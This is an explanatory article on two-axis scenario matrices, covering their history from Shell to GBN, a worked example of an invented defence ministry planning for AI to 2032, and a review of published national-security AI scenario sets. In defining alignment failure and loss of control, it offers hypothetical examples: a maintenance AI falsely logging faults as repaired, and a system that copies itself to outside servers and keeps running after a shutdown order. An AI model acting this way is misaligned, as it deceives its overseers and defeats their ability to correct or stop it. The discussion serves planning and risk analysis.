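# Two-axis scenario matrices for AI and national security

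## Scenario planning and the two-axis matrix

A two-axis scenario matrix is a planning tool for organisations that must commit money and people years before they know what conditions they will face. Planners pick two large uncertainties about the outside world, use them as the horizontal and vertical axes, and write a story of the future for each of the four boxes. Companies adopted the tool first, followed by governments and security think tanks, some of which now apply it, or looser versions of it, to advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

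Take an invented case. The defence ministry of a US ally is drawing up a plan that runs to 2032. Two questions about AI trouble its planners more than any others: whether progress will plateau or accelerate, and whether the United States or China will lead. Crossing the two gives this:

| | The United States leads | China leads |
|---|---|---|
| **AI progress accelerates** | The ally depends on American systems that change faster than it can train people to use them | The ally faces an opponent whose systems improve every few months |
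| **AI progress plateaus** | Familiar tools spread slowly through allied forces | China fields mature, cheap systems in large numbers |

The planners cannot know which box will turn out to be right, so they ask how a draft decision, such as buying nearly all military AI from American suppliers, would fare in each. That decision looks sensible in the left-hand column, but in the right-hand column it may tie the ministry's forces to the second-best systems for a decade. The planners can then change the decision, pay for a hedge, or list early signs that the right-hand column is coming about.

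### The vocabulary of scenarios

In this tradition, a scenario is a coherent story of one possible future, written to test plans rather than to predict. In *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, Crawford adopts a working definition in which a scenario is set in the future, deals with forces outside the organisation, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story, and belongs to a group of meaningful alternatives. A scenario set is the group of scenarios that one project publishes together. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) observe in *The current state of scenario development* that people in the field use the word more loosely, for almost any description of an alternative future, whether or not it tells a story.

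Scenarios are built from driving forces, which are any trends, actors or events that could change the answer to the question the scenarios are for. In the ministry's case, these might include the supply of advanced chips, Chinese military spending and the number of young people available to recruit. Planners sort these forces by how settled they are. A predetermined element is a driving force whose course they treat as settled, so it appears in every scenario. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, explained the idea with monsoon rain. Once heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. The number of young people available to recruit is a predetermined element for the ministry, since everyone who will turn twenty in 2032 is already alive.

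A critical uncertainty is a driving force that planners judge both highly important and highly uncertain. Planners draw it as an axis, with two contrasting outcomes, called poles, at its ends. The poles of the ministry's first axis are "plateaus" and "accelerates". Two axes form four quadrants, and planners develop one scenario from each. A configuration is one combination of outcomes across all the uncertainties under consideration, including those that are not axes. If the ministry also cares whether its alliance with Washington holds, there are eight configurations but still only four quadrants, so each quadrant covers two configurations.

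### From RAND to Shell

Most histories of scenario planning begin with Herman Kahn, a strategist who worked from 1948 to 1961 at the RAND Corporation, the American defence research institute. Kahn urged officials to think through nuclear war and its aftermath in detail, as situations that might really arise. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, add that Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others developed a form of the practice in France at the same time. The American school came to assign probabilities to outcomes, while the French school focused more on which future people ought to want.

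In 1965 the oil company Royal Dutch Shell introduced a computer-driven planning system that looked six years ahead. That same year it put a company veteran, Ted Newland, in a small office in London and told him to think about the future. Newland's group grew into a scenario team. Pierre Wack, who joined from Shell's French subsidiary, became its best-known member, largely because he later published an account of the work.

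Writers on scenarios disagree about where the matrix came from. Bishop and colleagues credit it to Wack in the 1970s, while Wilkinson and Kupers write that two-by-two matrices were never core to Shell's practice. Wack's own account shows how both claims could have arisen.

He did draw one. While still in France he crossed the availability of natural gas, the only fuel there that could compete with oil, with the future of the French oil regime, which favoured national companies and held down Shell's market share. Gas might prove plentiful or scarce, and the regime might stay as it was or liberalise under European Community policy, which gave four potential scenarios. (The handbook *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* dates the exercise to 1968, though Wack's own diagram bears the title "1970 scenarios". No surviving notes explain why he chose those two variables.)

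Wack thought little of the result. Working out all four scenarios in the detail of a normal Shell plan would have nearly quadrupled the work, and combining obvious uncertainties had produced only obvious, simplistic and conflicting strategies. He came to call such sets "first-generation" scenarios. He valued them as a study tool, because examining how the uncertainties affected one another helped his team begin to notice which things were certain.

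Shell's next set also had four scenarios, but they did not come from crossing two axes. One continued the existing forecast. The other three assumed, in turn, a tripling of the tax that oil-producing governments took, a halving of economic growth, and a larger market share for coal and nuclear power. Top managers could do nothing with them. Wack's team then shifted its focus from variables to what each oil exporter would want. It used a second matrix, with oil reserves on one axis and a country's capacity to spend oil revenue on the other, to classify existing countries rather than to generate futures. Wack found that no exporter had both ample oil and ample use for the money, so the governments best able to pump more had the least reason to do it.

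The six scenarios of September 1972 grew out of that finding and fell into two families. In the first, oil supply was interrupted around 1975, and the scenarios differed in whether private enterprise, government or no one dealt with the interruption. In the second, there was enough oil. The team wrote this second family largely to show managers how much would have to go right for that to happen, and nicknamed one of its scenarios "three-miracles".

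Shell's later practice does not resemble a four-box grid either. By the mid-1970s sets of three scenarios were common, but managers tended to pick the middle one as a best guess, and from 1989 two became the norm. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) describes a return to three, built around the tension between market efficiency, social cohesion and security. Wilkinson and Kupers's version is better supported on this point, because Wilkinson spent nearly a decade on the Shell team and the two interviewed almost all of its surviving veterans. Wack tried the matrix early, found it unhelpful for decisions and moved on. Its use as a standard procedure is a later simplification.

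### Global Business Network and the Pentagon

Peter Schwartz standardised the matrix. He ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s and later promoted the matrix at Global Business Network (GBN), a consultancy founded in 1987. His book *The Art of the Long View* (1991) was a best-seller. Bishop and colleagues found that the matrix had been the default technique ever since, and that most practitioners did not know more than two dozen others existed. The wider tradition around Shell and GBN is called intuitive logics, in which a group builds scenarios by judging what could cause what, without assigning probabilities. *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Ramirez and Wilkinson, 2014) pointed out that people interpret the matrix differently even within this tradition, although researchers had already labelled the method "standard". The matrix is now widely used. The United Nations Development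 Programme (UNDP), for example, teaches it by plotting fast or slow technological adoption against high or low social cohesion.

Kahn had worked on nuclear war, so American defence planners knew scenarios long before GBN existed. In a well-documented case of GBN's own involvement in defence planning, the Pentagon hired Schwartz in 2003 to examine what sudden climate change would mean for national security (WBUR, *Abrupt Climate Change*, 2004). Schwartz and Randall (2003) based *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications* on an event about 8,200 years ago, which researchers attribute to a shutdown of the ocean circulation that carries warm water into the North Atlantic. They imagined a repeat, with harsher winters and drier soils in some regions, leading to skirmishes and wars over scarce resources. According to IEEE Spectrum, they delivered the study in October 2003 to Andrew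 Marshall, the Pentagon's long-serving head of net assessment, and someone leaked it to *Fortune* the following February.

The climate scientists Schwartz and Randall consulted supported the project but warned that the scenario was extreme, partly because such changes would probably strike a few regions rather than the whole globe. Schwartz and Randall printed the warning on the first page. They were recommending that the government treat the danger as a security matter, and a serious possibility was enough to justify that. The study is a single scenario, with no axes or quadrants. It shows that GBN's way of reasoning from a plausible story had reached the Pentagon by 2003, but not that the matrix had.

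### What scenarios are supposed to do

Practitioners in the intuitive-logics tradition say that scenarios are good for testing plans and for changing how managers see their situation. Shell used them to test plans. After the 1972 round, it asked its larger refining and marketing companies to evaluate their current strategies against two of the scenarios in which supply failed, then check the answers against one in which the world muddled through. In 1973 the team added two "phantom" scenarios that delayed the oil shock by five and fifteen years. Nobody on the team believed in these scenarios, but they used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that came late.

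Audiences appreciated the 1972 presentations, but Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. He concluded that managers make decisions using a mental model of the world, and that a document would not change their decisions unless it changed that model. From then on he judged scenarios by whether they led managers to question their own picture of reality.

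It is doubtful that scenario planning made Shell better at anticipating events. Wilkinson and Kupers, who are sympathetic to the practice, found no solid examples of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies did, even in the 1970s. They value scenarios for helping companies adapt faster and for bringing out assumptions that people would otherwise have left unspoken. Cornelius and colleagues, two of whom worked for Shell, do credit the scenarios with anticipating the first oil shock, the oil price fall of the mid-1980s and the Soviet collapse. Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* repeats the well-known story that Shell rose from seventh to second among the oil majors, but notes that scholars dispute the cause.

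A forecast gives one expected path, usually on the assumption that tomorrow will resemble today, and it goes wrong when that assumption does. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982. It shrank by 1.8 per cent. Instead of looking for a better single forecast, Wack gave managers several futures, each of which had to be plausible, and attached no probabilities to them. Because scenarios are not forecasts, a poor record of prediction would not be a failure by the method's own standards. A reader who assumes that each of the ministry's four boxes has a one-in-four chance is adding a probability that the planners never gave.

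Although this tradition avoids probabilities, its founders at Shell ranked their scenarios by likelihood, in words and occasionally in figures, when they thought they knew enough to do so. Wack described the supply-failure family of 1972 as the "most likely outcome", and by 1973 his team had dropped the rival family and was treating the disruption as predetermined. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough new oil at 30 per cent in each oil province, and very low for all of them at once. (With only three provinces, and independent luck in each, it would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3 per cent.) That estimate was one reason for calling the scenario that depended on these finds a set of miracles.

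### The AI terms

The ministry's planners also need terms for what AI might do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Organisations define this threshold differently, so two statements about "AGI by 2032" may refer to quite different systems. For the ministry, an example would be a single system that could do the jobs of its intelligence analysts, contract lawyers and software engineers about as well as they do.

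Alignment failure means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Suppose the ministry instructs a maintenance system to raise the share of vehicles that are ready for use, and the system raises the reported share by recording unrepaired faults as repaired. Staff who notice can still retrain the system or switch it off. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system, for example because it has copied itself to outside servers and keeps running there after the ministry orders a shutdown.

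AI agency is the degree to which AI systems plan and act on their own, and so count as actors, not just instruments. A program that drafts a memo on request has very little agency. A program has a good deal of agency if an officer tells it to defend a network and it then works for three days, choosing what to inspect, writing repairs and handing tasks to copies of itself. High agency does not imply an alignment failure, because the program may be doing exactly what the officer wanted.

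Diffusion is the spread of AI capability beyond the leading developers and states, including to criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. An example would be an extortion gang breaking into hospital networks with tools as good as those a major intelligence service had two years earlier. Capability can spread through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter the models. If the gang downloads such a model and retrains it to stop refusing harmful requests, the developer cannot recall the copy.

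## How a two-axis matrix is built

*Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) reports that practitioners' published versions of the intuitive-logics procedure range from five steps to fifteen or more. In versions that end in a matrix, a group generally lists driving forces, scores them and keeps two. The ministry's planners will start with ten forces. Before drawing the axes, they will remove diffusion, AI agency and alignment failure at three different steps, each for a reason that seems sensible at the time.

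Suppose an outside facilitator runs the sessions for twelve participants: eight military planners, two budget officials and two AI specialists. Their scores and votes below are invented.

### The question and the list of forces

The minister, as sponsor, chooses the decision the scenarios should inform (the focal question) and the year they end (the horizon). She asks how the ministry should divide its AI budget among American suppliers, other suppliers and its own staff between now and 2032.

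Wording the question around suppliers presents AI as something the ministry buys, so a system that pursues unintended aims looks like a product defect for the supplier to fix. If she had asked what could leave the armed forces unable to operate in 2032, the same planners would probably have put alignment failure near the top of their list.

Participants then list driving forces. In the eight-stage version that Wright, Bradfield and Cairns describe in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, people work alone first and then as a group, writing each force on a sticky note. One of their sample notes is numbered 124, so the ministry's list of ten is very short. Facilitators usually prompt people with headings (political, economic, social, technological, environmental, legal) so nobody forgets a whole area.

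Scenarios deal with outside forces, so the basic method leaves the organisation out of them. The organisation's managers ask afterwards how they would cope in each one. This suits the ministry of a small ally, but it would suit the Pentagon less well because the Pentagon's own orders could help decide which country leads in AI.

People also tend to list what is already on their minds. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns warn that reasoning forward from familiar causes and issues in the news gives plausible scenarios that surprise nobody. They describe a remedy called backwards logic, in which participants imagine an extreme failure to meet one of the organisation's objectives and work out what could have caused it. The ministry's planners might imagine that most of their AI-dependent equipment is out of use for a week in 2031. Looking for causes, they would soon think of a criminal gang with a downloaded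 model, or a maintenance system that had been hiding faults for months, possibilities that come up less readily when people list trends.

### Scoring for impact and uncertainty

Each participant now scores every force from 1 to 10 twice, once for its impact on the focal question and once for how uncertain its outcome is. The facilitator averages the scores and applies cut-offs that the group agreed on beforehand. A force that averages at least 7 for both impact and uncertainty is a critical uncertainty. One that averages at least 6 for impact and 4 or less for uncertainty is a predetermined element. The group drops all other forces.

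| Driving force | Impact | Uncertainty | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | 9 | 9 | Becomes an axis |
| Whether the United States or China leads in AI | 9 | 8 | Becomes an axis |
| Reliability of the alliance with Washington | 9 | 7 | Loses the vote on axes |
| Alignment failure in military systems | 7.5 | 8 | Loses the vote on axes |
| AI agency | 8 | 7 | Merged into AI progress |
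| Supply of advanced chips | 8 | 7 | Merged into the US–China lead |
| Diffusion to non-state actors | 8 | 3 | Predetermined element |
| Chinese military spending | 7 | 4 | Predetermined element |
| Number of young people available to recruit | 6 | 1 | Predetermined element |
| Public acceptance of military AI | 4 | 6 | Dropped |

The score of 9 for uncertainty about AI progress needs some defence, because so much of the matrix depends on it. In July 2026 the UK Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios for 2030, ranging from a slowdown with less disruption than expected to a take-off in AI progress (Global Government Forum, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, 2026).

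Forecasters are just as far apart. The AI Futures Project is known for expecting fast progress. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every four to four and a half months. At that rate, it would double sixteen to eighteen times in six years, growing by a factor of at least 65,000. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed a panel of experts for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050, eighteen years after the ministry's plan ends.

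The AI Futures Project's figure is a rate of improvement on tasks, while the institute's is a date for AGI under a demanding definition that requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Progress on tasks could therefore be fast even if AGI arrives late. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so the slow end of the range deserves less weight than the panel's expertise would suggest. But informed people still disagree about whether the ministry will meet anything like AGI during its plan, so a 9 seems fair.

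Averaging the scores hides disagreement among participants. Both AI specialists gave alignment failure a 10 for impact and the other ten participants gave it a 7, for a mean of 7.5. The table would look the same if everyone had scored it near 7.5, yet the two people who know most about the subject think it could matter more than anything else on the list. Wright, Cairns and colleagues also point out that the basic procedure has no safeguard against differences in status, and that junior participants may keep quiet about opinions their seniors would dislike. Secret scoring would help, as would requiring the group to discuss any force on which the scores differ by three points or more.

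### Setting aside and merging

The planners now set the predetermined elements aside as background. These include Chinese military spending, the number of recruits, and diffusion, meaning the spread of AI tools to criminals and terrorists. The planners gave diffusion a 3 for uncertainty because they are sure it will happen, but they are much less sure what criminals and terrorists will do with the tools. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns describe the uncertainty score both as uncertainty about how a factor will turn out and as uncertainty about what its impact might be. Diffusion scores low in the first sense and high in the second, and the facilitator happened to ask only about the first. As a result, gangs in all four stories have tools about two years behind those of the leading states. Nobody writes a story in which the gap is six months, or in which governments slow the spread.

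Next the planners cluster the remaining forces, grouping those linked by cause and effect under a single name. In the example from Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, eight notes on topics such as interest rates, zoning and developers' interest in the inner city become "level of growth in inner city housing". The group decides by discussion, using only its own sense of what causes what. The ministry's planners put chip supply under the question of which country leads. They put AI agency under the pace of AI progress because they expect more capable systems to do more on their own.

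Agency often grows as AI progresses, but it can also grow without any progress. An armed service can let a model it already owns run for three days without approval, where the model previously needed approval at every step. Once planners merge the two forces, "AI progress plateaus" comes to imply that AI remains a tool that acts only when instructed, though no one has argued for that.

The order of these steps varies. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns cluster before they score, and participants define two extreme outcomes for every cluster before deciding which clusters matter most. This may be the only practical order when there are more than a hundred notes on the wall. But if the ministry had clustered first, AI agency would never have had its own scores. Because the ministry scored first, anyone who reviews the exercise can see that AI agency had an 8 and a 7 before it was merged into another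 force.

### Choosing the axes

Four critical uncertainties remain: the pace of AI progress, the US–China lead, the reliability of the alliance, and alignment failure. They could form six pairs.

*Scenarios: facilitation worksheet* (UK Government Office for Science, 2024) describes a way to choose the two axes. Groups of four to eight people start with at least ten critical uncertainties from an earlier workshop and turn each into a candidate axis. They sort the candidates into two categories, such as technological and social, and each person votes for the most significant one in each category. The two winners become the axes of the matrix. The step takes 45 to 60 minutes.

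The ministry uses the categories "technological" and "political". In the technological category, AI progress received nine votes and alignment failure three. In the political category, the US–China lead received seven votes and the alliance five, so one switched vote would have produced a tie.

Voting by category stops a group from choosing two axes that are nearly the same. It also rules out two of the ministry's six pairs before anyone votes, including AI progress with alignment failure. That matrix would have separated a future in which AI progress accelerates and military systems pursue aims their users did not intend from one in which progress accelerates and the systems behave as intended. The planners never compared it with the matrix they chose, because both uncertainties were in the same category and only one could be selected.

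*The Scenario Planning Matrix*, a practitioner's guide from Serious Insights, favours axes whose poles diverge and whose ideas can support a good story. In its education example, whether students help design their own learning is a better axis than whether teaching happens in classrooms or online, because both kinds of teaching already exist and suggest fewer stories. Alignment failure would have done well by these criteria. The guide also observes that clustered uncertainties tend to rank higher. Clustering helped AI progress in the ministry's vote, because people who cared about agency could vote for the AI progress cluster, which now included it.

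### Defining the poles and checking the corners

An axis needs two poles that are extreme but still plausible. UNDP advises planners to make them clear and specific, and gives "Rapid, equitable adoption" and "Slow, uneven adoption" of AI as an example. Those poles combine speed with fairness, so the axis has no place for fast adoption that benefits only a few. The sample axis from the Government Office for Science has a similar fault. One end is a short pandemic with decisive responses and fast vaccine development, and the other is a long pandemic with disorganised responses and slow vaccine development. A long pandemic with a decisive government response would not fit anywhere on this axis.

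Taken literally, the ministry's labels "plateaus" and "accelerates" leave out the possibility that AI keeps improving at its 2026 pace, which could transform the ministry's work well before 2032. The planners decide that "accelerates" will cover the 2026 pace and anything faster, and that "plateaus" will mean the length of task AI can complete stops doubling by 2029. This makes the word "accelerates" slightly misleading, but the scenarios now cover the most obvious extrapolation.

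Before writing the scenarios, the planners should check that all four combinations could happen. The Government Office for Science omits this check, going straight from drawing the matrix to describing the four futures. UNDP does ask planners to consider how drivers influence one another, but mainly to identify which drivers matter most. If one axis strongly influences the other, some combinations become implausible. For example, if the ministry had crossed the US–China lead with China's access to advanced chips, it would have been hard to write a scenario in which China leads without the chips.

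A combination passes if someone can describe a believable chain of causes that leads to it by the horizon. In Wright, Cairns and colleagues' account, participants negotiate what counts as plausible, which makes it easier for a confident majority to dismiss what only two specialists believe. The ministry's doubtful box is the one where AI progress accelerates and China leads. A budget official objects that American export controls will keep China short of chips. The group keeps the box after one of the specialists suggests that a Chinese laboratory might find a training method that needs fewer chips. The box now depends on that assumption, and the planners should state it in the story.

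The two uncertainties that lost the vote have not gone away. They bring the number of configurations to sixteen, or four to a quadrant, and the writers of each story will usually describe only one. (Morphological analysis keeps all sixteen in view.)

### Writing the stories

Bishop and colleagues found that most scenario methods concentrate on producing a scenario's logic and offer very little help with writing the story. The Government Office for Science gives groups fifteen minutes for each quadrant. They move from one flip chart to the next, adding ideas about work, politics, the economy and so on, and someone writes up the narratives after the workshop. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns want more detail, with a separate group for each story setting out the key events, their order and the reasons for them.

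The Government Office for Science also suggests giving the scenarios names with a common theme, and not giving a flattering name to the scenario one prefers. The ministry's planners choose railways as their theme.

In the **Express** scenario, AI progress accelerates and the United States leads. In 2028 American developers begin releasing major new systems every few months. The ministry gets early access because its country is a close ally. By the time officers finish training on one version, the supplier has withdrawn it, so the ministry hires contractors to operate the next. By 2032 its war plans depend on American software that none of its own staff can check.

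In the Branch Line scenario, AI progress plateaus and the United States leads. Larger training runs stop paying for themselves in 2028, investors push American companies to sell what they already have, and prices fall. Translation, logistics and maintenance tools spread slowly through allied forces. Well-trained armies with competent procurement do better than those with slightly newer software.

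**Other Platform (AI progress accelerates, China leads).** A Chinese laboratory finds a way to train leading systems with far fewer advanced chips, so export controls lose much of their effect. By 2030, Chinese cyber and planning systems are improving every few months. The US government reserves its best models for its own forces, so the ministry receives older versions at a time when it needs the newest ones.

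**Freight (AI progress plateaus, China leads).** When progress slows in 2028, Chinese and American models end up about equally good, so manufacturing now matters more than research. China installs adequate AI in very large numbers of drones and ships, while the ministry waits for small deliveries of expensive American equipment.

Stories written by colleagues from one organisation are likely to reflect its assumptions. Wright, Cairns and colleagues recommend that another group challenge each finished story, using either devil's advocacy, in which critics probe one proposal, or dialectical inquiry, in which groups develop rival proposals and then debate the assumptions behind them. They cite a 1989 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner that compared both techniques with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Participants rated the adversarial techniques higher, both for the quality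 of the outcome and for how well they challenged assumptions. These ratings came from questionnaires, so they are better evidence of how participants felt about the process than of whether the decisions worked.

Wright, Bradfield and Cairns also describe a role-playing exercise. People from outside the scenario team each play a stakeholder, say how they would react to events in the story, and then respond to one another's reactions. In *Other Platform*, someone playing an American supplier might object to Washington's restrictions, and the story would have to change.

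### Grid or frames

"China leads" has different meanings in *Other Platform* and *Freight*, because China has the best systems in one story and the most systems in the other. Whether this is a mistake depends on how the planners interpret their matrix. Ramirez and Wilkinson contrasted two interpretations, which they called grid and frames, and argued that scenario planners should choose between them openly.

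The matrix can be read as a grid in which each axis is a scale, every possible future has a position, and the four stories sit towards the corners. The ministry could measure AI progress by the length of task a system can complete, and leadership by how American and Chinese systems perform in the same military trials. It could then mark where the world stands today and plot its movement each year. On this reading, *Freight* has a flaw, because China does not win those trials in the story. The planners would have to rewrite the story or change the measure.

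When the four boxes are treated as frames, each represents a different way of seeing the world. The axes help people find these frames, but nobody needs to measure anything. In *Express*, the ministry thinks of AI as a service it rents from a stronger ally. In *Freight*, it thinks about factories and stockpiles, and "leading" rightly means something different. Because the stories have different priorities, they can challenge the ministry's habits of thought. However, planners cannot plot a position or say exactly when one future has given way to another.

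The choice between a scale and a frame also affects what a matrix can include. To plot alignment failure on a grid, the ministry would need a scale, perhaps the number of serious incidents per thousand systems in use. To treat it as a frame, the ministry would need only a story in which officers no longer assume that their systems will act in their interest.

Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012) report in *Scenarios: A Hero's Journey across Turbulent Systems* that critics say working from axes creates a "flatland" of futures, in which people have not sufficiently examined the ideologies and worldviews they already hold. For example, all four of the ministry's stories assume that states compete and that they use AI to do so.

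### Signposts and the budget test

A signpost is an observable sign that one of the stories is coming true. The ministry's analysts, rather than the workshop participants, pick one for each axis, because the analysts have to collect the data. If independent tests at the end of 2028 still show task length doubling at least every six months, they will treat the top row as more likely. If Chinese systems beat American ones in the ministry's own trials two years in a row, they will shift their attention to the right-hand column.

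Regular monitoring also keeps the scenarios in use. According to case studies of Nokia and the Norwegian oil company Statoil, described by Wright, Cairns and colleagues, combining scenarios with a watch for early signals gives top managers a continuous service, while separate scenario exercises leave gaps. But analysts tend to watch only for events that the scenarios include. The ministry, for example, has no signpost for alignment failure, although it could easily count a rise in falsified maintenance reports.

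The last step is to test a decision. Workshops can easily end before this step. The Government Office for Science lists examining a policy in each quadrant under "optional next steps", and its *Futures Toolkit* treats scenarios and policy stress-testing as separate tools.

The ministry's draft budget gives 80 per cent of its AI money to one American supplier, under a contract that runs to 2032. In *Express*, the forces get excellent systems, provided the contract includes upgrades. In *Branch Line*, the systems work well, but the ministry is locked into its price while prices fall everywhere else. In *Freight*, it gets good equipment in small numbers. In *Other Platform*, it is paying for second-best systems that fall further behind the best every few months.

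Wright, Cairns and colleagues note that planners usually record such judgements with ticks and crosses, which don't show trade-offs between objectives. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns describe a more careful procedure that Goodwin and Wright developed. Planners choose their objectives, design alternative strategies, and rank every combination of strategy and scenario from best to worst on each objective. They then add up the ranks and provisionally choose the strategy that does best.

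The ministry compares its draft with a split budget, which gives half the money to the American supplier and the rest to domestic firms, other allies and staff training. On the objective of having effective forces in 2032, where 1 is the best of the eight combinations, the planners rank them like this:

| | Single supplier | Split budget |
|---|---|---|
| *Express* | 1 | 2 |
| *Branch Line* | 3 | 4 |
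| *Freight* | 7 | 5 |
| *Other Platform* | 8 | 6 |
| **Sum of ranks** | **19** | **17** |

The split budget wins narrowly on the first objective because it does less badly when China leads. On cost, the other objective, a small volume discount makes the single supplier's contract slightly cheaper than the split budget in all four scenarios, so it takes ranks 1 to 4 (a sum of 10) and the split budget takes 5 to 8 (a sum of 26). If the ministry simply adds the ranks for both objectives, the single supplier has the lower total and wins by 29 to 43. A discount of one per cent would give the same ranks as a discount of forty per cent, because ranks don't show how large a difference is. Adding the ranks also gives all four scenarios equal weight.

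The exercise is more useful for improving the draft than for choosing the best option. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns suggest checking three things when rare events could be very damaging: whether an organisation can scale the option up or down later, whether the option diversifies what the organisation depends on, and whether insurance could limit the loss. A right to leave the contract in 2029 would make the single-supplier option much less dangerous in *Other Platform*, and the ministry could use the signposts to judge when to consider leaving.

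None of the four stories covers the case in which a single supplier is probably most dangerous. If the supplier's model has a hidden tendency to pursue the wrong aims, nearly all the ministry's forces have the same fault at the same time. The split budget would limit the damage, but the table doesn't show this benefit because alignment failure was voted out three steps earlier.

### Starting with the stories

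The procedure so far is deductive because planners choose the axes first and derive the stories from them. Schultz, Crews and Lum credit this approach to Jay Ogilvy, one of Schwartz's colleagues at GBN. In *Plotting Your Scenarios* (2004), Ogilvy and Schwartz also described an inductive approach, in which planners start with pieces of a story and may then look for an underlying structure.

A group can begin with a striking event. A participant at the ministry might propose that in March 2030 officers order a network-defence system to shut down, but copies of it keep running on outside servers. The group asks what would have to happen first, and what each government would do next. Other participants propose other events, and the group combines those that belong together and drops those it cannot explain, until it has a small set of stories that differ in ways that matter to the minister.

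Another way to choose the axes is to start with the organisation's "official future", the one its plans already assume. For the ministry, this is probably a future in which American AI systems keep improving, Washington keeps selling them, and they work as documented. Planners then look for forces that could break each assumption. They would identify the alliance and alignment failure almost immediately, without having to vote them above the US–China lead or AI progress.

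The inductive approach demands more of participants. They have no scores to average and no obvious point at which to stop, so a persuasive speaker can fill the set with variations on a favourite worry. An outsider would also struggle to reconstruct why one scenario was kept and another dropped, whereas anyone can see from the ministry's table what happened to diffusion. A deductive workshop is also easier to schedule. The Government Office for Science's version takes three hours and twenty minutes, including breaks, from choosing the axes to naming the four futures.

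## The axes that national-security AI scenarios use

The ministry's planners settled on AI progress and the US–China lead as their axes. People who write AI scenarios for security policymakers ask related questions, but some ask more than two, or allow more than two answers to each. They can also mean quite different things by "progress" and "leads".

### Three published sets

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, crosses a question that has two answers with one that has four, which gives eight scenarios. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, crosses three questions with two answers each to get eight "worlds". Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman is a law student who used to build AI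 systems for the US government. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, has a strict two-axis matrix with four quadrants. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal surveyed foreign policy experts in 2026 about where on that matrix the world will be in 2035.

These three sets meet a narrow rule. Each came out between 2023 and 2026, was written at least partly for people who make security policy, names its uncertainties, and gives every combination of outcomes its own scenario. The last condition excludes the five scenarios that the UK Government Office for Science published in July 2026 and the five in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that used morphological analysis. Five is a prime number, so five scenarios can't match the full set of combinations from two or more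 uncertainties.

| Set | Date | Uncertainties | Scenarios | Alignment failure | AI agency | Diffusion to non-state actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues (RAND) | July 2025 | How centralised AGI development is; who gains power from it | 8 | Story only | Story only | Part of an axis |
| Sullivan and Feldman | January 2026 | Superintelligence or a plateau; whether catching up is easy; whether China is racing | 8 | Story only, as loss of control | Story only | Part of an axis |
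| Brandt and Segal (CFR) | 2026 | How many actors can build frontier AI; how coherent AI governance is | 4 | Not an axis; the survey asks about AI accidents | Not an axis; the survey asks about autonomous weapons | An axis, but only for actors that can build frontier AI |

"Part of an axis" means that non-state actors could fall at one end of an axis, but so could rival countries or large companies.

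None of the three sets in the table has an axis for alignment failure or AI agency, which supports the common claim that these rarely become axes. All three have an axis for how widely AI capability spreads, so the same claim about diffusion is misleading. However, none of these axes separates spread among governments and large companies from spread to criminals and terrorists. CFR's version comes closest, but it counts only actors that can develop frontier AI themselves, which excludes an extortion gang with a downloaded open-weight model.

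These three sets are a small sample, and not a random one, since all are American and date from July 2025 or later. Even if half of all such sets gave alignment failure an axis, three picked at random would all lack one an eighth of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The rule also excludes sets that use more uncertainties, which have more room for alignment failure and non-state actors. For example, *AI National Security Scenarios*, a Canadian workshop report, lists attacks by rogue actors first among its security risks.

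CFR's is the only strict four-quadrant set in the table, but defence ministries, NATO bodies, war colleges and defence journals may have published others. A ministry can also easily run a workshop like the invented one without publishing anything. The table therefore gives only a minimum count and is a poor guide to how many exist.

### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. They looked for scenarios with very large effects, even unlikely ones, because a small chance of catastrophe can justify a response. After reviewing the literature, they drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers (including former policymakers), and revised them.

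The draft scenarios differed considerably from the final set. Pavel and colleagues had organised them around whether people would succeed in governing AGI. Success could mean an age of discovery under strict controls, or a decision to halt development. In the three failure scenarios, AGI becomes dominant, one country or coalition seizes control of it, or non-state actors use it to create a "neo-medieval" world of weakened states.

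The interviewees regularly said the result would depend on how centralised AGI development was. They also disliked describing the result as the United States simply winning or losing. Pavel and colleagues built the two final axes around these views. They warn that most interviewees were AI experts, so the scenarios may reflect a focus on technical matters.

The centralisation axis runs from a single actor or small coalition leading AGI development to several or many actors developing it. High computing costs and strict controls on advanced chips push towards centralisation, while a breakthrough that makes training cheap would push the other way. Pavel and colleagues also chose this axis because US policy can influence it, for example through export controls. The White House can therefore partly decide how centralised development is, but for the invented ministry it is an outside force.

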